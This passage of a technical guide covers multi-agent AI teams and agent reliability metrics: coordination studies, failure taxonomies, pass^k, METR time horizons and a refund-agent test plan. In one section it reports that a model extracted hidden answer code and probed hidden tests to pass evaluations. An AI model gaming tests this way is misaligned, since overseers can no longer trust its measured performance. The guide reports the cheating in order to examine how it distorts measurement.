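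The table shows how often a single agent succeeded and how the score changed for two kinds of team. The changes are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
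| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralized teams did best on web search (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). On software repairs and Minecraft, hybrid teams had the smallest drops, at 2.1% and 39.1%. Across all benchmarks and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3%.

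The traces show why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much. To assess a company, one agent can read news and regulations, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and an orchestrator can combine what they find. A single agent reading the same sources in turn ran out of steps before it had covered enough. In Minecraft, a single agent took three steps to look up the recipe for a wall, place the materials and craft it. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the messages used up the budget.

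From these results, Kim and colleagues derive a threshold. In their fitted formula, adding agents changes the predicted score in proportion to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's score, in standard deviations from the average. The expression turns negative when P exceeds 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. The reasoning is that a weak agent leaves many failures for others to correct, while a strong one leaves little for a team to add except the cost of coordination. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repairs and command-line tasks. Each score there came from only 20 tasks, however, and was uncertain by roughly 20 points either way.

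The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than it looks. The threshold depends on the −0.236 term, which was clearly significant in the plain analysis but not after corrections for testing many terms at once or for having only six benchmarks. The term that survived both corrections was the single agent's score by itself, which shows that tasks that are easy for a single agent tend to be easy for teams too, not that teams stop being useful on them. The averages also include exceptions. Decentralized teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralized teams did worse on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34.4% of the time. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. A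 single-agent score above 45% is a reason to doubt that a team will help, but a lower score doesn't mean that a team will.

Stronger models have come out since the experiment. If the same threshold applies to them, more tasks now lie above it, so teams should be worth using for fewer tasks at a fixed budget.

### What error amplification means

The study reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These are trace-level figures. They estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent set at 1. They don't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. A separate, task-level measure compares failure rates directly:

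A = (1 − success rate of the team) / (1 − success rate of a single agent)

On average, independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so A = 0.630 / 0.534, or about 1.2.

| Measure | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per attempt | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Extra turns | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
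| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the low figure for centralized teams to the orchestrator, which checks the workers' results before combining them. The independent agents had no such check, because the final step joined their results without comparing them or taking a vote. A final step that ran tests might have given the independent agents a much better result.

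It is also unclear whether error amplification explains the differences in scores. With the other measures included in the formula, the coefficient for trace-level amplification was 0.014 and not statistically significant (p = 0.658).

The whole formula calls for similar caution. It has 20 parameters and explained about 37% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373) on results it hadn't been fitted to. A formula with four parameters, based on the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, did almost as well (R² = 0.360), so the measures of coordination added almost nothing. One likely reason is that the researchers used the same value of each measure for an arrangement across all six benchmarks, so these measures can't reflect how coordination varies with the task.

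The formula was better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting a score. It picked the best of the five in 87% of the held-out cases, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a formula based on capability alone. But those cases came from the same benchmarks used to fit the formula. When the researchers left out an entire benchmark, its scores were hard to predict, so an organization with a new kind of task would still have to run its own comparison.

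The budgets may not have been quite equal either. Single agents and centralized teams had nearly the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The teams must therefore have used more tokens, so the matched budget presumably excluded some of their communication. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, which makes their losses stronger evidence against them.

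### The dispute of June 2025

Two companies that build agents published apparently opposite advice a day apart in June 2025. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advises against splitting work among agents. In its example, one agent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. The first makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine the mismatched parts.

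Yan argues that sending both agents the original request won't solve this, because the earlier conversation and tool results also affect what the request means, so his first principle is to share full traces. Even then, two agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices and may draw in different styles. His second principle is that every action carries implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results. The choice of cents in the gift card example is one such decision. Yan's default was one agent working through the task in sequence, with a separate model to condense the history on very long runs.

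Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that searches the web and writes reports. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context in case the context fills up. It then creates subagents, which search different parts of the question in parallel and return only their findings. The lead agent decides whether to search further, and a last agent adds the citations. On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. In one example, the team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent's slow, sequential searches failed.

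Anthropic reports that early versions of its system created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic also instructs it to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research.

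The two companies disagreed less than the titles suggest, because they were writing about different kinds of work. When two agents run the same search, the user pays twice for one result, whereas conflicting edits break the program. Anthropic itself wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

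Some of a team's advantage may come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. Anthropic's teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while its single agents used about four times as many. When Anthropic analyzed performance on a web-search benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation, and it concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where teams and single agents were meant to have equal budgets, the best teams gained only 9.2% on a related benchmark. The models and tests differ, but much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain probably came from the larger token budget. A team may still be worth using when the material is too large for one context, since a single agent couldn't use the extra tokens as well.

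Both companies have since changed what they build. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition now uses several agents, but usually lets only one write code while the others review or advise. Its reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best without the coding agent's context. This departs from the first principle of 2025, but agrees with the earlier finding that a judge without the revision history scored essays more accurately. These are the company's claims about its own product, without a comparison group or a count of false alarms. Cognition also sells a version of Devin that splits a large task among child agents and coordinates them, though Yan still considers unstructured swarms of agents mostly a distraction.

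In early 2026 Anthropic went further towards parallel writing by trying what it calls agent teams, in which many copies of Claude edit the same program at once. Yan notes that Anthropic also began testing a feature that lets its smaller models consult larger ones.

### How teams fail

Kim and colleagues draw on a taxonomy of failures by Cemri and colleagues (2025), *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?*. It has 14 failure modes, and it reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, a measure of how well people agree when they classify the same cases (1 is perfect agreement). The failures fall into three groups, which the gift card feature can illustrate:

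- **Specification.** The orchestrator never says whether amounts are in dollars or cents.
- **Misalignment between agents.** The database agent switches to cents, but the payment agent doesn't learn of it or ignores the message.
- **Verification.** Each part passes its own test, and nobody tries a purchase with a real balance before declaring the feature finished.

Better instructions help with the first problem, a shared record of decisions with the second, and a test of the whole feature with the third.

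In Kim and colleagues' traces, an orchestrator reduced some errors. Agents left out needed information in 8.3% of cases in centralized teams and 24.1% when they worked independently. But communication also causes failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where an agent can get instructions from the orchestrator and different information from another worker.

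*CooperBench* (2026) tests for such misalignment in code, with over 600 tasks based on 12 software libraries in four programming languages. Each of two agents adds a different feature in its own workspace, and the two can message each other. An agent could build either feature alone, but the two features may conflict if the agents don't coordinate. Pairs succeeded 30% less often on average than one agent that built both features. Diyi Yang, the paper's senior author, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the drop was nearly half for the best agents. Since the pairs worked as equals, the result doesn't show how well an orchestrator would have prevented the conflicts.

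*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that more capable language models were not reliably more cooperative. It tested eight models in a simple environment where they were instructed to help each other and lost nothing by doing so. An explicit protocol for sharing information roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to coordinate, while small incentives helped models that had the skill but didn't share information.

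Yan describes similar problems in Cognition's own teams. Managing agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little information on, and agents treated their child agents as if they could see the same information. By default, child agents didn't pass on discoveries that their siblings needed. In the gift card example, the database agent might find that the shop already stores every price in cents and not tell the other two agents. The shop can reduce that risk by having all agents read and update a single file of decisions.

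### How many agents

The number of possible conversations grows faster than the number of agents. Three agents form three pairs and sixteen form 120, since n agents form n(n − 1)/2. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve for the total number of turns,

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which predicts about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, so doubling the team nearly triples the turns. With a fixed budget, each agent has little left for its own work once there are more than three or four. The curve describes averages over the arrangements, and the best size also varied by model. In their test of larger teams, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

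In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tried teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. But total tokens kept rising, and this part of the study didn't measure the quality of the result, so it doesn't show that eight is the best size. If one agent used 10,000 tokens and eight used 40,000 between them, for example, the number per agent would halve, but the customer would pay four times as much for the application.

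The study also tests a centralized team with specialized roles on five applications. The team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older multi-agent system, but used four times as many tokens. In a comparison with Claude Code working as a single agent, the team completed 85.7% and Claude Code 82.0%. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer. A difference of 3.7 points over five tasks could easily be chance. The token counts are also doubtful, since one Claude Code run supposedly produced over 1,000 lines of working code from 1,174 tokens, or about one token per line.

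### Two large coding runs

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three kinds of processor.

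There was no orchestrator, and the agents didn't message each other. Each worked on its own copy of the code in a repeating cycle:

1. The agent claims a task by adding a small file with the task's name to a shared folder. If another agent has already claimed it, the version-control system forces a different choice.
2. It does the work and runs the tests.
3. It merges the other agents' latest changes, uploads its own and deletes the claim.
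4. The harness starts a new session with an empty context, and the agent reads the project's notes to find out what to do next.

The agents therefore shared the code, the notes and the list of claims, unlike ordinary independent agents. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

The task was easy to divide at first because the compiler had to pass hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could pick a different failing one. Adding agents stopped helping when the task became compiling the Linux kernel. The kernel was effectively one enormous test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

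Carlini used GCC, a C compiler known to work, to make the task divisible again. His harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again until it had isolated the fault. Different agents could then work on faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, so the harness also had to search for such pairs.

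GCC also provided a way to check the result, but few projects have a finished, correct version of the product to compare against. Yan similarly objects that this run and other large demonstrations had a simple success criterion that a program could verify, which most real software lacks.

Even here, the tests didn't cover everything. The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but the code it produced ran more slowly than code from GCC with all optimizations turned off. It also still had to call GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks. He couldn't fully fix several of the remaining faults. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. In summarizing the review,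 Willison adds that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates the implementation.

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was larger still. In July 2026 it came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 50 workflows and one supervising engineer. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read, so most of the checking must have been automatic. A port suits this kind of work because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and its files suggest a way to split the task. A harness can also run both versions on the same input and compare the results, much as Carlini did with GCC, but this can't reveal a fault that both versions share. The port's size and speed also don't show how well the division of work succeeded.

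### Choosing an arrangement

A sensible rule is to start with one agent and add others only if all of these are true:

- The single agent fails often. If it already succeeds about half the time, better tests or a separate reviewer will probably help more than a team.
- Each part has a test that can pass before the other parts exist.
- The shared decisions, such as names, formats and units, are written down before the agents start.
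- On a sample of real tasks, the team does better than one agent with the same budget.

For the payment client, one agent should write the code and a second, with a clean context, should review it. If the shop wants to compare the fees and terms of 40 payment providers, it can split the reading among several agents, because they won't interfere with each other and one agent can combine their notes. The gift card feature is a less clear case. A single agent could probably build it, but if the shop wants to use several, it should first write down that amounts are in cents and add a test that buys something with a $25 card.

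While a team is running, its trace can show whether coordination is costing more than it yields.

| Sign in the trace | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents run the same search or fix the same bug | The parts overlap | Redraw the boundaries or have agents claim tasks |
| Every part passes its test, but the whole fails | The parts depend on a decision nobody wrote down | Add it to the specification and test the parts together |
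| Messages increase, but finished parts don't | The team is too large or the parts depend on each other | Remove agents or do the parts in order |
| The orchestrator rewrites most of what it receives | The workers lack context that only the orchestrator has | Give the work to one agent |
| Most agents wait for one to finish | The task is mainly sequential | Use one agent for that stretch |

The shop can also calculate what each additional success costs. Suppose one agent completes 60% of tasks at $2 per attempt and a team completes 66% at $8. Over 100 attempts, the team costs $600 more and completes six more tasks, so each additional success costs $100. That may be reasonable for a fault that stops customers from paying, but not for a misaligned button.

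## Measuring reliability over many steps

The 60% and 66% in that example are averages over 100 attempts. An average doesn't show whether an agent would do the same task correctly tomorrow, or how much its chance of success would drop on a task twice as long.

### How errors compound

Suppose a run has 50 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, all 50 steps go right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. Now suppose the agent or its tests catch and repair 80% of the errors. Only 0.2% of steps then leave an error behind, and the chance of success rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. With an error rate e, a share c of errors repaired and n steps, the chance of success is

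(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

| Steps | 1% errors, none repaired | 1% errors, 80% repaired | 0.1% errors, none repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 67% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 14% | 37% |

Repairing 80% of a model's errors has the same effect as using a model that makes a fifth as many. Customers can often improve the tests that catch these errors, even though only the supplier can retrain the model.

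The formula assumes that every step is essential, that errors are independent and that repair works as well late in a run as early. None of these assumptions holds in real runs. Many steps aren't essential. For example, opening an irrelevant file only wastes a call. Errors also cluster. Suppose half the runs start from a sound plan and never go wrong, while the other half start from a poor plan and go wrong at 2% of steps. The average error rate is still 1%, but 68% of runs succeed instead of 60.5%, because the errors are concentrated in half the runs.

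An early mistake can also cause later ones, as Sinha and colleagues showed in an experiment with running totals. The later mistakes affect the result only when the agent could have recovered from the first. In that case, a history full of mistakes may lower the share of errors the agent repairs.

The formula is therefore more useful for estimating how much recovery helps than for predicting a success rate, which a team has to measure on whole runs. The same applies to multi-agent systems. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents without evidence that they fail independently, since agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

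### At least one success, or all of them

Two measures describe repeated attempts at one task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,  pass^k = pᵏ

With p = 0.8 and four attempts, pass@4 is 99.8% and pass^4 is 41%.

The first figure suits work in which failed attempts do no harm and a checker can pick out a good one. The shop could have an agent write four versions of the payment client and keep one that passes the tests, although retries help less if the tests accept faulty versions. The second figure suits work that has to go right every time. When an agent answers refund requests, nobody picks the best of four answers. The single-run rate gives the share of customers who get the right answer, and pass^4 gives the chance that four customers with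 the same request all get it.

Both formulas need the success rate on a particular task, not an average over tasks. If an agent always solves 80% of its tasks and never solves the rest, pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80%. Most agents fall between this case and the independent one. GPT-5.5, for example, had a 37.4% success rate on Sierra's harder support tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded four times out of four on 2% of them, but it did so on 20.6%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes earlier work that found the same pattern in METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

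To estimate pass^k for a task, a team should run it more than k times and count the groups of k runs that contain only successes. With s successes in n runs, the estimate is

C(s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For eight successes in ten runs, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate is 33%. Putting 0.8 into the simpler formula gives 41%, which is too high on average, because raising a noisy estimate to the fourth power inflates it. The team can then average the estimates over its tasks.

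### Four dimensions of reliability

Success rates also don't measure how an agent behaves when conditions change or how much damage it does when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and the 26 airline support tasks in τ-bench that have no known faults.

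| Dimension | How they measured it | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, actions and costs | Still low, with no dependable improvement |
| Robustness | Compared ordinary success with success after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models already coped well with faults and formats; modest gains on rewording |
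| Predictability | Had the agent rate its confidence after each task | Confidence matched success rates better, but separated successes from failures better only on τ-bench |
| Safety | Had a model judge which rules the agent broke and how serious the violations were | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds were still the most common |

The two results for predictability can differ because they measure different things. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is well calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which of its outputs to check. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

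The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average. This score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

Part of that gap may come from the way they score consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, the consistency of its outcomes is

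(2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. But five failures also score 1, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. If it improves, its score falls almost to zero as its success rate approaches half, then rises again. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that this is because large models have more ways to attempt a task. Another possible explanation is that small models have more tasks that they fail on every run, which the formula scores as consistent. A team should therefore look at consistency and accuracy together.

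The study used one harness per benchmark and, where the model allowed it, a setting that minimizes randomness, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. The conference version corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint's calculation of outcome consistency.

The review by Pan and colleagues, from September 2026, adds two dimensions for agents that act on the world or keep a memory. Recoverability is whether people or software can detect, stop and reverse a failure. Governability is whether people can audit the agent's decisions and constrain them over time. Under the review's stricter definition of success, all k attempts should leave the stored data correct and cause no side effects. The review also counts it as reliable behavior when an agent lacks evidence and stops to ask for help.

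Its other main requirement is that failure counts be reported with a measure of use, such as tool calls or hours of work. In its data on self-driving cars, ranking companies by the total number of times their cars left autonomous mode gives a different order from ranking them by the number of times per mile. None of the review's three case studies involves a language agent, so they don't test its proposals for agents.

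### What a time horizon measures

None of these scores shows how an agent's chances change with the length of a task, which is what METR's time horizons are for. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply that chance falls, and h is the 50% time horizon. A five-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

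It also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all five-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically by software. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unrealistic to support conclusions about ordinary work, and cites METR's statement that very few of them penalize mistakes. An agent that deletes a file and then restores it would not be penalized in such a test, but a similar mistake in a shop might lose a customer's order.

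The estimates also become very uncertain for the strongest models, because fitting the curve needs tasks that the agent fails. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were designed to take a person 16 hours or more (The Decoder, *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, 2026).

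When AI systems progress to tasks that take people ten times as long, the gain in ability depends on the starting length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

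### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Many users need a success rate well above 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate the horizon at any rate. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. This is the compounding formula with minutes as steps, and it gives

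S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The chance of success, S(t), halves each time the task length t grows by h, the 50% horizon, so doubling a task's length squares the chance. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.322h. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is close given the noise in the data.

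The prediction was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours and 49 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

One possible explanation is that the risk of failure falls during a task. An agent might often fail by misunderstanding the task at the start and seldom fail once it is on the right track. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, describes this with one more parameter:

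S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The risk falls over time if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ equals 1 and rises if κ is above 1. A reanalysis of METR's data found κ below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But with κ = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is still 44 minutes, and matching METR's estimate of 27 minutes would require a κ of about 0.48. Ord had expected an unusually low κ for this model and was puzzled when the estimate was close to those for other models. He suspects noise. METR also reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve, so an error in the curve's slope changes the ratio between them.

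Ord had pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that differences between tasks could produce the same pattern even if the risk never changed within a task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half, which happen to suit the agent, have one of 100 hours. Across all the tasks, the agent's 80% horizon is 22 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 170 minutes. The ratio is 0.13, although each task has a constant failure rate. The overall risk appears to fall because nearly all the longer tasks that the agent completes are ones with the 100-hour half-life.

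Zhao proves that a curve like METR's can't distinguish these explanations. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, the curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk within each task. Repeated runs provide more information, because with a constant risk, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in a single run of a two-hour task. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than that, the risk rises during a task.

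This test found no clear case of falling risk in METR's data. For the five leading models in the original release, it gave evidence against both a constant and a falling risk. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Three of the five leading models with usable data gave the same result when Zhao compared runs from separate batches. When he used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of ten models did. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody can check from these data. An apparent rise in risk might only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time.

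Someone choosing an agent can safely infer little from its 50% horizon about its horizon at high success rates. Ord notes that METR's curve and the survival curve fit the data about equally well, yet their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20.

### Cheating and newer measurements

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used trial submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

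| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. For a customer, the first method makes the most sense, since an agent that copies the answer hasn't done the work. It may still understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

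METR updated its measurements in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

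Results from ordinary work may be weaker still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) draws on data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He writes that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This suggests that a team shouldn't plan its work around a benchmark's horizon, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the two sets of tasks differ.

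### What another nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) argues that going from 90% to 99% is as hard as reaching 90%, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard again. Gorman, who trains software developers, expects the cost of good enough checks to exceed the gains from longer runs at some point, and suspects that runs of the best length will still involve a person. He bases his argument on experience with high-integrity software and gives no measurements of agents.

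Taken literally, the claim that each nine takes equal effort would not imply much of a barrier to long runs. A run with ten times as many steps needs about one more nine of reliability per step to keep the same chance of success, so the effort needed to make each step reliable enough would rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in length. Gorman also makes the stronger claim that effort rises exponentially towards infinity as reliability approaches 100%. The disagreement about long runs is therefore mostly about whether later nines take more effort than earlier ones or the same amount.

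*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson and colleagues (November 2025), describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Each model call proposed a single move. The system counted the proposals from several calls as votes and accepted a move only when it led by a set number of votes.

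If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case, the right move wins by a margin of m with probability

pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.99, a margin of one vote leaves an error in 1% of moves. A margin of three leaves about one error in 970,000 moves, and a margin of four about one in 96 million. Each additional vote in the margin reduces the error rate about a hundredfold. With a margin of four, the probability of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is 99%, and each move takes just over four votes on average.

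The puzzle suited this method unusually well. A known procedure determines the next move, the disk positions fit in a short prompt, and nothing outside the puzzle changes between moves. Each move also has a single right answer, so software can count votes by checking for exact matches. The method suits the payment client less well, because two correct versions of charge() may have almost no lines in common and nobody can list the steps in advance.

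Votes on ordinary work are also less independent. Iyengar's model judges, for example, accepted many of the same wrong answers. If most calls make the same mistake at some step, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The million-step run therefore shows that length alone doesn't make an agent fail. Gorman's expectation of rising costs seems more plausible for work that can't be split into small steps with easily compared answers.

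### A test plan

Suppose the shop wants an agent to answer refund requests without a person approving each one. Before relying on it, the shop could test it like this:

1. Write down what counts as a failure. A wrong refund counts, and so does a correct refund that the agent issued without checking who was asking. Record justified requests for human help separately, since an agent that passes on every request makes no mistakes and saves no work.
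2. Choose 60 past requests at random and run each one five times, restoring a copy of the shop's database before every run. Report the single-run success rate and the share of requests that the agent handles correctly all five times.
3. Repeat the test with reworded requests, and then with tools that fail in one call out of five, as in Rabanser and colleagues' experiment.
4. Have the agent rate its confidence after each run. If low ratings pick out most of the failures, the shop can send those cases to a person.
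5. For the failures the shop can least afford, such as paying the wrong customer, run 300 other requests once each.

The 300 runs are meant to rule out a failure rate higher than the shop wants. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. No failures in 300 runs therefore supports a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, when no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence is three divided by the number of runs.

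| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in the 300 runs raises the limit to 1.6%, and the shop would need about 470 runs with only one failure to support a limit of 1%. It should choose the number of runs before testing, because if it keeps going until it sees a long streak without failures, it will eventually get one by luck.

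The 300 runs in the second step can't replace those in the fifth. Five runs of one request tend to end the same way, so they provide less information than runs of five different requests. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per request and r is the correlation between them. With five runs per request and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs count as about 100 independent runs, so seeing no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 3%.

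Comparing two versions of the agent can take even more runs. The shop would need about 900 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 80% to 85% at the usual significance level. Testing both versions on the same requests usually reduces this number, because differences in difficulty then affect both equally.

Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, since it means 20 failures a month at 2,000 requests. Before the shop removes the person who approves refunds, it should multiply the limit by its request volume and by the cost of a failure. Pan and colleagues add that test results apply only to the configuration tested. If the shop changes the model, the instructions or a tool, it should rerun the tests that the change could affect.

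## Choosing a model for each step and counting the cost

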